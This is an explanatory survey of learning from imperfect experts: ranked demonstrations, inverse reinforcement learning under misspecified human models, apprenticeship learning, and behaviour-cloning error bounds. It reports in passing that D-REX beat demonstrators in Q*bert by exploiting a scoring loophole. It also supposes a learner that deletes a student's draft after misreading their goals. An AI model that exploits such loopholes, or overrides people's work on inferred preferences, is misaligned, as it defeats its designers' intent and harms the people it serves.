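Ranked demonstrations need to separate what makes behaviour good from what merely accompanies it. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favoured long games with no clear winner. A learner that compares expert and novice drivers might similarly infer that the aim is to drive an expensive car, if the experts happen to own them. To rule this out, it needs some pairs in which the better driver has the cheaper car.

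T-REX doesn't need a perfect ranking. On the Hopper robot, it tolerated about 15 percent of pairs being in the wrong order. When paid participants compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, their rankings matched the true scores on 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. It also learned useful rewards from recordings of a program in training, on the assumption that later attempts were better than earlier ones. Recordings of a person practicing might work too, at least while the person is improving.

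The ranking also has to reflect the goal we want the program to learn. If fans rank football coaches by how rarely they attempt a fourth down and fail, T-REX will learn a reward for avoiding those failures rather than for winning games.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, worked out when a learned reward is certain to produce a policy better than the demonstrations. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, with weights that total at most 1 in size, it is enough that

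suboptimality gap > e + 2m / (1 − γ)

Here m is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and e measures how far the trained policy's features differ from an optimal policy's. With γ = 0.9 and errors of up to 0.01, the last term is 0.2. The guarantee can then apply to a demonstrator who scores 1 point below optimal, but not to one who scores only 0.1 below. The closer an expert is to optimal, the more accurately the program has to learn the reward to guarantee beating them.

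The same paper introduces D-REX, which doesn't need people to rank demonstrations. It clones the demonstrator's policy, makes the clone act at random some fraction of the time, and ranks attempts with less randomness higher. This assumes that the demonstrator is better than chance and that more randomness makes performance worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks. In Brown and colleagues' nine tests, the fall was almost steady. D-REX beat the best demonstration in every test except Pong, although in Q*bert it did this by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

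D-REX can't correct a mistake the demonstrator makes every time. Its clone of the demonstrator repeats the mistake, and adding random actions makes the mistake rarer, so the demonstrations D-REX ranks highest contain it most often. If the Candidate Masters were the demonstrators, the program would learn that sacrificing the queen is part of the goal.

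## Inferring goals from an expert who is wrongly taken to be optimal

The argument for inferring an expert's goals on the assumption that the expert is optimal has two premises:

1. The expert's behaviour maximises the expert's reward.
2. The learner knows what the expert knows about the situation, the options and their consequences.

The conclusion is that the reward function that best explains the behaviour is the expert's own. Even if both premises are true, this doesn't strictly follow, because many reward functions explain optimal behaviour equally well and the designer has to choose among them.

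Expertise brings the first premise closer to the truth, because practice makes people choose better. But it also makes the second premise less likely to hold, because experts often know things that neither a novice nor the learner knows. An expert whose advantage comes from information the learner lacks may therefore be harder to learn from than a novice whose reasons the learner can fully see.

### How an error turns into a goal

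Suppose a delivery driver values time at $20 an hour and wrongly believes the coast road takes 9 minutes longer than it does. Nine minutes are worth $3, so the driver chooses as if the coast road cost $3 more than it does. An observer who has the correct travel times and assumes the driver is optimal will conclude that the driver dislikes the coast road by $3.

A person with a consistent error e picks the option a with the highest R(a) + e(a), where R is the true reward. A learner that assumes e is zero will infer R + e as the reward, no matter how many choices it observes.

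Testing the learned reward on new trips won't expose the mistake, because R + e predicts the driver's choices perfectly. The mistake will show if, for example, the driver gets a navigation app with accurate times. They will then start using the coast road, while a routing program built on the learned reward will keep avoiding it unless it saves more than 9 minutes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly distinguish between using inverse reinforcement learning to imitate someone, where the inferred reward only has to help the imitation, and using it to find out what someone wants, where the reward has to be correct.

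Knowing that a person makes mistakes isn't enough to correct for them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. But the student could also have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later, and a learner that allows only for random slips can't distinguish the two explanations. A learner that assumes the wrong bias can do worse. If it attributes the student's late nights of writing to giving too much weight to immediate pleasures, it may infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

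Even an optimal expert can mislead an observer who sees only part of a plan. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans discussed this problem in a 2017 blog post. Suppose a pianist practises scales every morning for 90 days before a competition. Each morning is boring and has a reward of -1, while the competition has a reward of 500, so the plan is well worthwhile. A recording of a single week contains seven mornings of scales and no competition. The reward function that best explains the recording is one in which the pianist enjoys scales. Experts are especially easy to misread this way because they spend so much time preparing for later events.

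### Three explanations for any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate an expert's errors from their goals, so estimating the two together from behaviour isn't enough to avoid these mistakes. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns goals into actions and includes all the person's biases. The person's policy is then p(R). To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

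Any reward function at all is compatible with this knowledge, because there is always some planner that turns it into the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that work for every policy:

| The person's planner | The person's reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else |
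| Does the same things whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

A surgeon who closes every wound with the same knot may love that knot and do what they love, hate it and always do what they hate, or tie it out of habit without wanting anything. The first explanation fully satisfies the expert-optimality assumption, which shows how easy the assumption is to satisfy.

This ambiguity is worse than the ambiguity about an optimal demonstrator's goals. Observing an optimal person in enough different environments can remove most of the ambiguity, but here it remains even though the observer already knows what the person would do everywhere.

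It also means that a machine built to help the person has no safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier proof that, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes it lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward function. Suppose the machine must choose between two actions whose rewards lie between −1 and 1, so that the worst possible mistake loses 2. A machine that always picks the same action risks losing 2, and one that tosses a coin still risks losing 1 on average.

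### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

More surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, although scientists usually do this when many explanations fit the same data. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

They argue that applying a correct planner to its reward function gives the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for the policy. Each pair in the table needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the shortest possible. The true pair probably needs much more code, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect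 seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such details.

A preference for simplicity can't distinguish someone's goals from their exact opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

The last step of the argument is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. The other steps are proved, but the proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, since a language could be designed to represent the true pair with a single character.

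Armstrong and Mindermann also answer several proposals for rescuing simplicity:

- *Count running time as well as length.* This doesn't rule out the person who acts from habit, since running that explanation takes about as long as running the policy. The other two pairs can also run quickly if the planner can read the program that computes the reward.
- *Limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function.* The habit explanation has the simplest possible reward function, and the other two have very simple planners.
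- *Require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex.* This rules out all three pairs, but one could split the situations into two groups and use the habit explanation for one group and the top row of the table for the other.

Examining how the person makes decisions might help. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and has to decide whether to match Bob's bet. She may want to win the money, or she may want Bob to win so that he feels flattered. If she matches the bet, either she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she wants Bob to win and has judged from his confidence that he will. Someone who could read her decision procedure could see whether she matches the bet when she thinks her chance of winning is good or when she thinks it is poor. For a human Alice, this would require knowing what the signals in her brain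 mean.

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible decision. They call these normative assumptions, and they think a learner needs some too.

Calling someone an expert can supply such an assumption. If we believe that people who are good at chess don't generally achieve the opposite of what they want, we can infer from a grandmaster's results that they want to win. This belief is much weaker than assuming that every move is optimal, but it's enough to rule out the perverse planner. We still can't tell from it which of the grandmaster's habits serve the goal and which are mistakes.

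### When a wrong assumption still gives the right answer

If every learner needs an assumption about how the expert chooses, and no simple assumption is exactly true, we need to know how accurate the assumption must be. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward function under which its model of the demonstrator produces the observed policy. They asked which errors in this model are harmless. By one standard, an error is harmless if the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward. A stricter standard requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

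| The learner's assumption | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even without an error |
| Boltzmann model | Any that leave the best actions the most likely ones | A wrong β only |
| Maximum-entropy model | Some, with no simple description | A wrong amount of randomness only |

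Assuming the demonstrator is optimal works badly because the learner must then treat the actions it sees in each situation as the best ones. If the demonstrator takes a suboptimal action, the learner infers the wrong set of best actions.

The Boltzmann model tolerates expert mistakes much better. Suppose an expert chooses among three treatments and picks them 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. A Boltzmann learner will rank the first treatment highest, which is correct if that treatment is the best, even if the expert's mistakes follow a completely different pattern from the one in the model. But if habit leads the expert to pick the second-best treatment 55 percent of the time, the learner will recommend the wrong one.

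A learner that needs only an optimal policy can learn from an expert who often makes mistakes, provided that the best action is the expert's most common one in every situation. This is a more useful test of an expert than whether they beat novices. The Candidate Masters beat most players, but they fail this test in the position with the familiar checkmate.

The test assumes the learner has the right discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate found that an error in either removes the guarantee for all three models. In 2022 they presumed that small errors would still lead to a similar reward, but left the question for later work.

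### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate (2024) returned to the question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, where they measure how far apart two reward functions are. They remove the parts of each function that don't affect how it ranks policies, rescale what is left to a standard size, and take half the distance between the results. This measure is 0 if the two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they are exact opposites.

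They proved that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, in any environment where actions make a difference. The same is true for the transition probabilities. Both results cover the optimality, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models.

The reason is that the terms γh(s′) − h(s), which we can add to a reward function without changing behaviour, cancel only if the learner uses the right γ. Suppose the learner assumes γ is 0.95 when it is really 0.94. The learned reward may include 0.95h(s′) − h(s), which equals 0.94h(s′) − h(s) plus a remainder of 0.01h(s′). If h is 1,000 in some state, the remainder adds 10 every time the person reaches that state. If the true rewards are around 1, the remainder will outweigh them.

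Another theorem concerns small errors in the observed policy. Suppose two people follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1. One thinks option A is better than option B by 0.01, and chooses A 50.25 percent of the time. The other thinks B is better by 0.01, and chooses A 49.75 percent of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but an error of half a percentage point in the observed choices is enough to mistake one person for the other. Skalse and Abate proved that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness, even if all the reward functions considered have the same magnitude.

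A wrong β, however, does no harm by their measure if the learner has unlimited data.

### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, agree that the worst case is bad but think it is unlikely. They describe the reward function by a list of parameters, such as the position of a landing pad, and measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They measure the error in the learner's model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model gives every action the right probability and grows as its predictions of the person's choices get worse.

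The paper's negative theorem applies when actions lie on a continuous scale, like the pressure on a pedal. For any set of recorded actions, there is a hypothetical person who differs from the learner's model by as little as we like, and for whom those actions are the most likely ones, but the squared error between that person's true parameters and the ones the learner infers is more than half of the largest possible.

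The construction gives the person a strong preference for exactly the pedal pressures in the recording, but only if their goal is very different from the one the learner would infer. Each preference covers such a narrow range of pressures that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to have biases that match the data so perfectly.

To rule out such cases, they assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is a curve that bends downwards everywhere as the reward parameters change, by at least an amount c. Roughly, this means that if making chocolate more rewarding has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making it more rewarding still will never make them more likely to choose vanilla. The expected squared error is then at most

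(2 / c) × the average divergence between the person and the model

For example, with c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves this bound. If the assumption holds, every improvement in the model of the person lowers the bound. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the assumption doesn't hold.

They also derive upper bounds on the divergence when a person has the wrong discount factor or false beliefs about how the task works. These bounds shrink to zero as the error does, but they can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is about 7.3. This is too loose to be useful, since a model that picks one of the four actions at random never has a divergence above 1.4. The discount factors would have to agree to within about 0.0001 for the bound to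 fall to 0.1.

The experimental results are more encouraging than the formula. In grid worlds, simulated people had to choose between a distant goal of unknown value and a nearer one worth 1. Some underestimated the chance of slipping off course, and others cared too little about later rewards. The error in the inferred value grew at most in proportion to the divergence.

Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off to one side. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Its model of the players started as a near-optimal pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation program. The learner located the pad more accurately as its model of the players became more accurate.

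This is evidence that small errors in the learner's model needn't be disastrous when the expert has human biases, but the test was fairly easy. The learner had to find only one number, and the researchers improved its model by mixing in the policy it was trying to match, which engineers modelling an expert don't have.

### Where the two accounts disagree

The theorems are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of reward parameters fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward can move a reward function a long way without changing what the person should do, and two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together even though they make opposite behaviour optimal. They call the assumption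 about curves opaque, and point out that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often it holds.

Skalse and Abate's results also have limits, because they describe what can go wrong when the learner considers every possible reward function, including ones with an enormous h. Skalse and Abate accept that a learner that considers fewer reward functions might avoid some of these problems, as long as the true one is still included, and that other distance measures might allow weaker guarantees.

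How accurately we need to model the expert therefore depends on how much we already know about their goal. If we know that a pilot wants to land on a pad and only need to find out where it is, a rough model of the pilot's mistakes may be good enough, as it was in Lunar Lander. But when we know nothing about what the expert values, a slightly wrong discount factor can make the inferred goal useless, and we can't work out the expert's discount factor from their skill at the task.

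### Learning the expert's biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a demonstrator's biases instead of assuming them. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. They added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the program the demonstrator's goals for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. In the other, they gave it none of the goals but started it with a model of an optimal planner, which it adjusted to fit the behaviour.

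The demonstrators were programs moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged the risk of slipping off course, and some chose nearby rewards over larger ones farther away. Each type also had a noisy version. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that a program could earn by planning with the inferred reward function.

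| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Biases learned, some goals known | Biases learned, no goals known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Noisy (Boltzmann) | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

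Learning the biases worked better on average than either fixed assumption. But consistent biases did surprisingly little harm to the learner that assumed optimality, while noise was often disastrous for it. Shah and colleagues suggest that this learner only needed the demonstrator's final position. If a biased demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, the learner can identify that square and plan its own route there. An expert's consistent mistakes therefore matter less when the goal is a place or result the expert does reach, and more when the learner must also infer how the expert weighs one thing against another.

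The program's neural network could only approximate good planning, and the resulting loss was larger than the gain from learning the biases. When the demonstrator was optimal, the inferred reward earned 98.1 percent of the maximum with an exact planner and about 87 percent with the neural network.

The results also illustrate Armstrong and Mindermann's point. The version of the program that started with neither known goals nor an optimal planner was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do, but its inferred rewards earned only 2.6 percent of the maximum. With the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4 percent of actions in new grids, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner. Assuming that the demonstrator was nearly optimal led to far better inferred goals, despite the less accurate predictions.

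### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that an expert's mistakes can help a learner infer the reward, if the learner knows what kind of mistakes to expect. An optimal person who prefers A to B always chooses A, whether A is better by 1 or by 5. A person who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 chooses A 73 percent of the time in the first case and 99.3 percent in the second, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals how strongly they prefer A. Chan and colleagues proved that in some tasks optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while behaviour that follows the Boltzmann model reveals it completely.

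Other experiments changed parts of Bellman's equation to simulate people who made different mistakes, such as being too optimistic, too short-sighted or too confident that they could control chance events. In 20 small random environments, the learner had to identify the true reward function from 64 possibilities, and it knew exactly which mistake the person was making. For every type of mistake except one, which distorted how people perceive gains and losses, some degree of the mistake led to better inferences than optimal behaviour did.

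A driving simulation shows why. The driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much the driver wanted to go fast. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the learner found out almost nothing about which one the driver had. A driver who planned three steps ahead also merged if speed mattered little, but drove off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. Watching this driver gave the learner about half of the information it needed to identify the reward function.

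The benefit depends on having the right model of the mistakes. When Chan and colleagues' learner wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. It often did better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it knew the type of mistake but not its exact degree, and even when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

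This result is hard to compare directly with the apparently much milder effect of consistent biases in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. Chan and colleagues measured how much probability the learner gave to the true reward function, while Shah and colleagues measured how well a program could do with the inferred one. A learner can be wrong about most of a reward function and still find the best square. Both teams used simulated people because nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one.

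If optimal behaviour can hide how much someone cares, a highly skilled demonstrator isn't always the most informative one. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. These people would choose worse actions in order to be understood, as good teachers already do.

### Experts who are teaching

An expert who makes coffee efficiently when alone might, when teaching someone else, also point out where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot has been left on the hot plate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this situation as a game between a person who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't, in which both act to maximise the person's reward. They proved that in some of these games the person does better by departing from optimal behaviour, even if the robot learns as though the demonstration were optimal.

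In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. The person first makes two items, in any combination. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more:

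| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot then makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

Two staples would be the optimal demonstration, but the robot would infer from them that the person strongly prefers staples. By making one of each instead, the person gives up 0.02 but gains more than 4 overall. Making one of each is the best strategy whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

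A robot that still assumes the demonstrator is optimal will act correctly here, but it will wrongly conclude from seeing one paperclip and one staple that θ is exactly 0.5. This mistake could matter later. If θ is really 0.45 and the robot has to choose between making 100 paperclips and 95 staples, it will make the paperclips, which are worth 45, when the staples are worth 52.25. A robot that models the person as teaching will infer only that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55. If it simply uses the midpoint, it will make the same wrong choice, but because it represents its uncertainty, it could ask the person first.

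Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learns to navigate a grid from a demonstration. One grid had two areas of high reward. An optimal demonstrator went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the highest reward was and little else. A demonstrator trying to teach visited both areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot consistently inferred a more accurate reward from teaching demonstrations than from optimal ones, and lost less reward when it acted on what it had learned.

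The teaching worked best when the robot expected the demonstrator to be fairly reliable but not perfect. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the demonstration. One that expected perfect behaviour learned little, because many reward functions have the same optimal path and the teacher could not show which one was right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that people with experience of training robots will choose demonstrations that teach well over ones that earn the most reward. The teachers in their experiment were programs, so the results don't show how well people do this. Still, the prediction implies that an engineer who asks an expert for a demonstration may get different behaviour than an engineer who records the expert at work. For example, a driving instructor might slow down at an empty junction to show a pupil where to look. A program that assumes the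 instructor is driving optimally would infer that the instructor likes to cross junctions slowly.

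## Copying an expert's actions and the limits it sets on the learner

A program that only copies the driving instructor will also slow down at empty junctions. This wastes a little time, but it doesn't lead to a false conclusion about what the instructor wants, because the program doesn't infer the instructor's goals. It succeeds if it drives about as well as the instructor.

We can split a copy's suboptimality gap into two parts:

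V(best) − V(copy) = [V(best) − V(demonstrator)] + [V(demonstrator) − V(copy)]

Suppose the best policy earns 100 points, the demonstrator 80 and the copy 77. Of the 23 points between the copy and the best policy, 20 come from the demonstrator's own shortfall and 3 from imperfect copying. Theorems about imitation usually limit only the loss from copying, so they hold whether or not the demonstrator is optimal. To work out how far the copy is from optimal, an engineer also has to find out how far the demonstrator is from optimal.

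### Matching what the expert achieves

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee of this kind for a method that uses IRL without needing the right answer from it. They assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise a reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and that the reward is a weighted sum of features. The designer knows the features, such as which lane the car is in, but not the weights w. Adding up each feature over time, with later steps discounted, gives a list of totals μ(π) for every policy π. The policy's value is each total multiplied by its weight:

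V(π) = w · μ(π)

Two policies with the same totals therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are. Suppose a bus driver's totals are 6 for punctuality and 4 for comfort, and a copy's are 5.9 and 4.05. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the driver's value is 5.4 and the copy's is 5.345. With any other weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, the two values differ by no more than 0.11, the distance between the two sets of totals. The learner knows this without knowing how the driver weighs comfort against punctuality.

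Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a policy with nearly the same totals as the expert:

1. Start with any policy and work out its totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.
4. When the margin is small enough, stop and mix the policies so that their average totals come as close as possible to the expert's.

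The second step is a form of IRL, since it estimates a reward function that would explain the expert's success. But the algorithm uses this estimate only to guide its search, and the estimate can still be wrong when the algorithm stops. In 2026, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still presents the method as a replacement for the harder problem of recovering the true weights.

In a driving simulation, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all of them. In the "nasty" style, the aim was to hit as many cars as possible. The demonstrator was in contact with another car 12 percent of the time and the copy 13 percent. Most people would consider this terrible driving, but the algorithm's guarantee covers only how the copy compares with the demonstrator.

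The guarantee rests on a conservative estimate of how many demonstrations the learner needs. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a highest possible score of 10, the formula requires about 19,000 demonstrations to be 95 percent sure of coming within 1 point of the expert. In the simulation, the learner produced a recognisable copy of the expert's driving from a single drive.

The guarantee also depends on the designer choosing suitable features. If the features leave out something the driver cares about, the copy may do worse by an amount that depends on how much of the reward is missing. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) adds that the guarantee holds only if the designer has scaled the features correctly. A difference of 0.1 in a feature measured in kilometres becomes a difference of 100 if the driver's reward uses metres.

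### Beating the expert with extra knowledge

A learner that matches the expert's feature totals can't do much better or much worse than the expert. Syed and Schapire (2007) removed the upper limit in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* by also asking the designer whether each feature is good or bad. The designer still doesn't need to know how much each feature matters.

One method treats learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent then picks the weights that make this policy look worst compared with the expert. Since every weight is zero or more, the opponent's best choice is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead over the expert is smallest. The learner therefore looks for a policy whose smallest lead is as large as possible. The best policy's smallest lead is never negative, because the learner can always at least match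 the expert.

Syed and Schapire tested the method on a simulated motorway with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Copy that matches totals | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
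| Syed and Schapire's method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Copy that matches totals | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Same method with no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical, so the learner gained nothing from watching the bad driver. All its improvement came from being told that collisions are bad. The fast driver did influence the learner, which kept up the speed and accepted some collisions to do so. If the designer isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad, the learner has to allow for both possibilities. Syed and Schapire show that the method then goes back to mimicking the expert.

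### How small errors add up

Both methods let the learner try out policies, either in the real environment or in a model of it. A behavioural cloner has only the recordings, and a small mistake can take it into a situation they don't cover. A good driver rarely drifts onto the verge, so a program trained on that driver's trips has hardly any examples of how to get back onto the road.

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each of which can cost at most 1, and the copy chooses differently from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. The copy's total cost is then at most

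cost of the expert + T²ε

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that on some tasks the learner's loss does grow with the square of T, the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains this growth with a learner that never recovers from its first mistake. If the learner errs with probability ε at each step, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it earns no reward from that step to the end.

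If ε is one in a thousand, such a copy loses 4.9 points on average in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 points in a task of 200 steps. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. A copy that recovered immediately from each mistake would lose only 0.1 points in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced, gives the learner practice in recovering from mistakes, because the expert labels the situations that the learner reaches. The extra loss is then roughly uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and ε now measures disagreement with the expert in those situations. If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T.

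DAgger also requires the expert to give good advice about situations that a good driver avoids, which is a different skill from driving well. If expertise depends on having met similar situations before, as it seems to in chess, the expert's advice may be least reliable in these situations, where the learner most needs it.

Even an optimal expert's action can be wrong for the learner. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three rows, where the aim is to stay out of the bottom one. The expert goes straight along the middle row and never slips. The learner sometimes slips down a row on its second step and can't get back up. If it copies the expert and goes straight on the first step, a slip puts it in the bottom row. A learner that practises learns to move up first, so that a slip only takes it to the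 middle row, and it matches the expert's score.

Standard IRL methods need a lot of practice because they solve a new reinforcement learning problem every time they change their guess at the reward. In the worst case, the amount of practice grows exponentially with the length of the task. Swamy and colleagues reduce it by starting some practice runs from places the expert visited, much as knowing a few points along the right path helps someone find their way through a maze.

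### A better result for plain copying

For more than a decade, researchers took the T² bound to mean that cloning was a poor choice for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the usual way of training a cloner does better than that bound. They state explicitly that the demonstrator can be any policy and need not be optimal.

The improvement comes from how the program measures its errors. Instead of counting wrong actions, it adds up ln(1/p), where p is the probability that it gave to the action the expert took. Giving that action a probability of 99 percent costs 0.01, while giving it 1 percent costs 4.6. Suppose the total reward for a task lies between 0 and R, the learner chooses among N possible policies, one of which is the expert's, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. After n demonstrations, the copy's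 loss compared with the expert is at most

8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ. The length of the task doesn't appear. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, there are a million candidate policies and we want to be 95 percent sure, then 1,400 demonstrations bring the copy to within about 10 percentage points of the expert's success rate, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

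This doesn't contradict the T² bound, which assumes a fixed error rate per step. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, so if the copy uses the same rule at every step, they lower its error rate per step. When each step has its own reward, R and the loss grow only in proportion to the length of the task. Foster and colleagues also proved that no method, including DAgger, can do better than this without further assumptions.

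The result assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. This assumption fails if the expert acts on information the learner can't see. Foster and colleagues accept that cloning is often unstable in practice and that asking the expert for help often works. They conclude that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

In their analysis, when a demonstrator's choices vary, the bound gains a term that shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. The term depends on how much the value of the chosen action varies. A footballer who shoots left or right with an equal chance of scoring adds nothing to it. An optimal demonstrator never adds anything, because they vary only between equally good actions, but someone who makes the same mistake every time adds nothing either. Copying a demonstrator therefore takes fewer demonstrations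 when the value of their actions is consistent, and optimality helps only because optimal demonstrators don't make occasional mistakes.

### Better and worse demonstrators

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the demonstrator's skill matters when robots learn from people. Two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators steered robot arms by remote control, each giving 50 demonstrations per task. Another set had 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator. The researchers trained one cloner that uses only the current situation and another that also uses recent steps.

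The table gives the success rates of the copies on a simulated task in which the robot fits a square nut over a rod.

| Demonstrations | Plain cloner | Cloner with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from the inexperienced pair | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 from the adequate pair | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 from the experienced pair | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 experienced and 100 inexperienced | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 300 from all six people | 52.7% | 78.0% |
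| 200 from one experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |

With the same number of demonstrations, learners that copied the experienced pair succeeded far more often than those that copied the inexperienced pair, and 200 demonstrations from one good operator produced better results than 300 from a mixed group. The single operator's demonstrations were also the only set in a single style, so we can't tell how much of that advantage came from skill and how much from consistency.

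Adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations to the experienced pair's made the plain cloner worse. The cloner with memory seemed to improve, although its results varied a good deal between training runs. Poor demonstrations therefore aren't always harmful, and a learner that can interpret them may benefit from the extra examples. On an easier task, moving a drinks can between bins, the cloner with memory succeeded 92 percent of the time after learning from the inexperienced pair alone.

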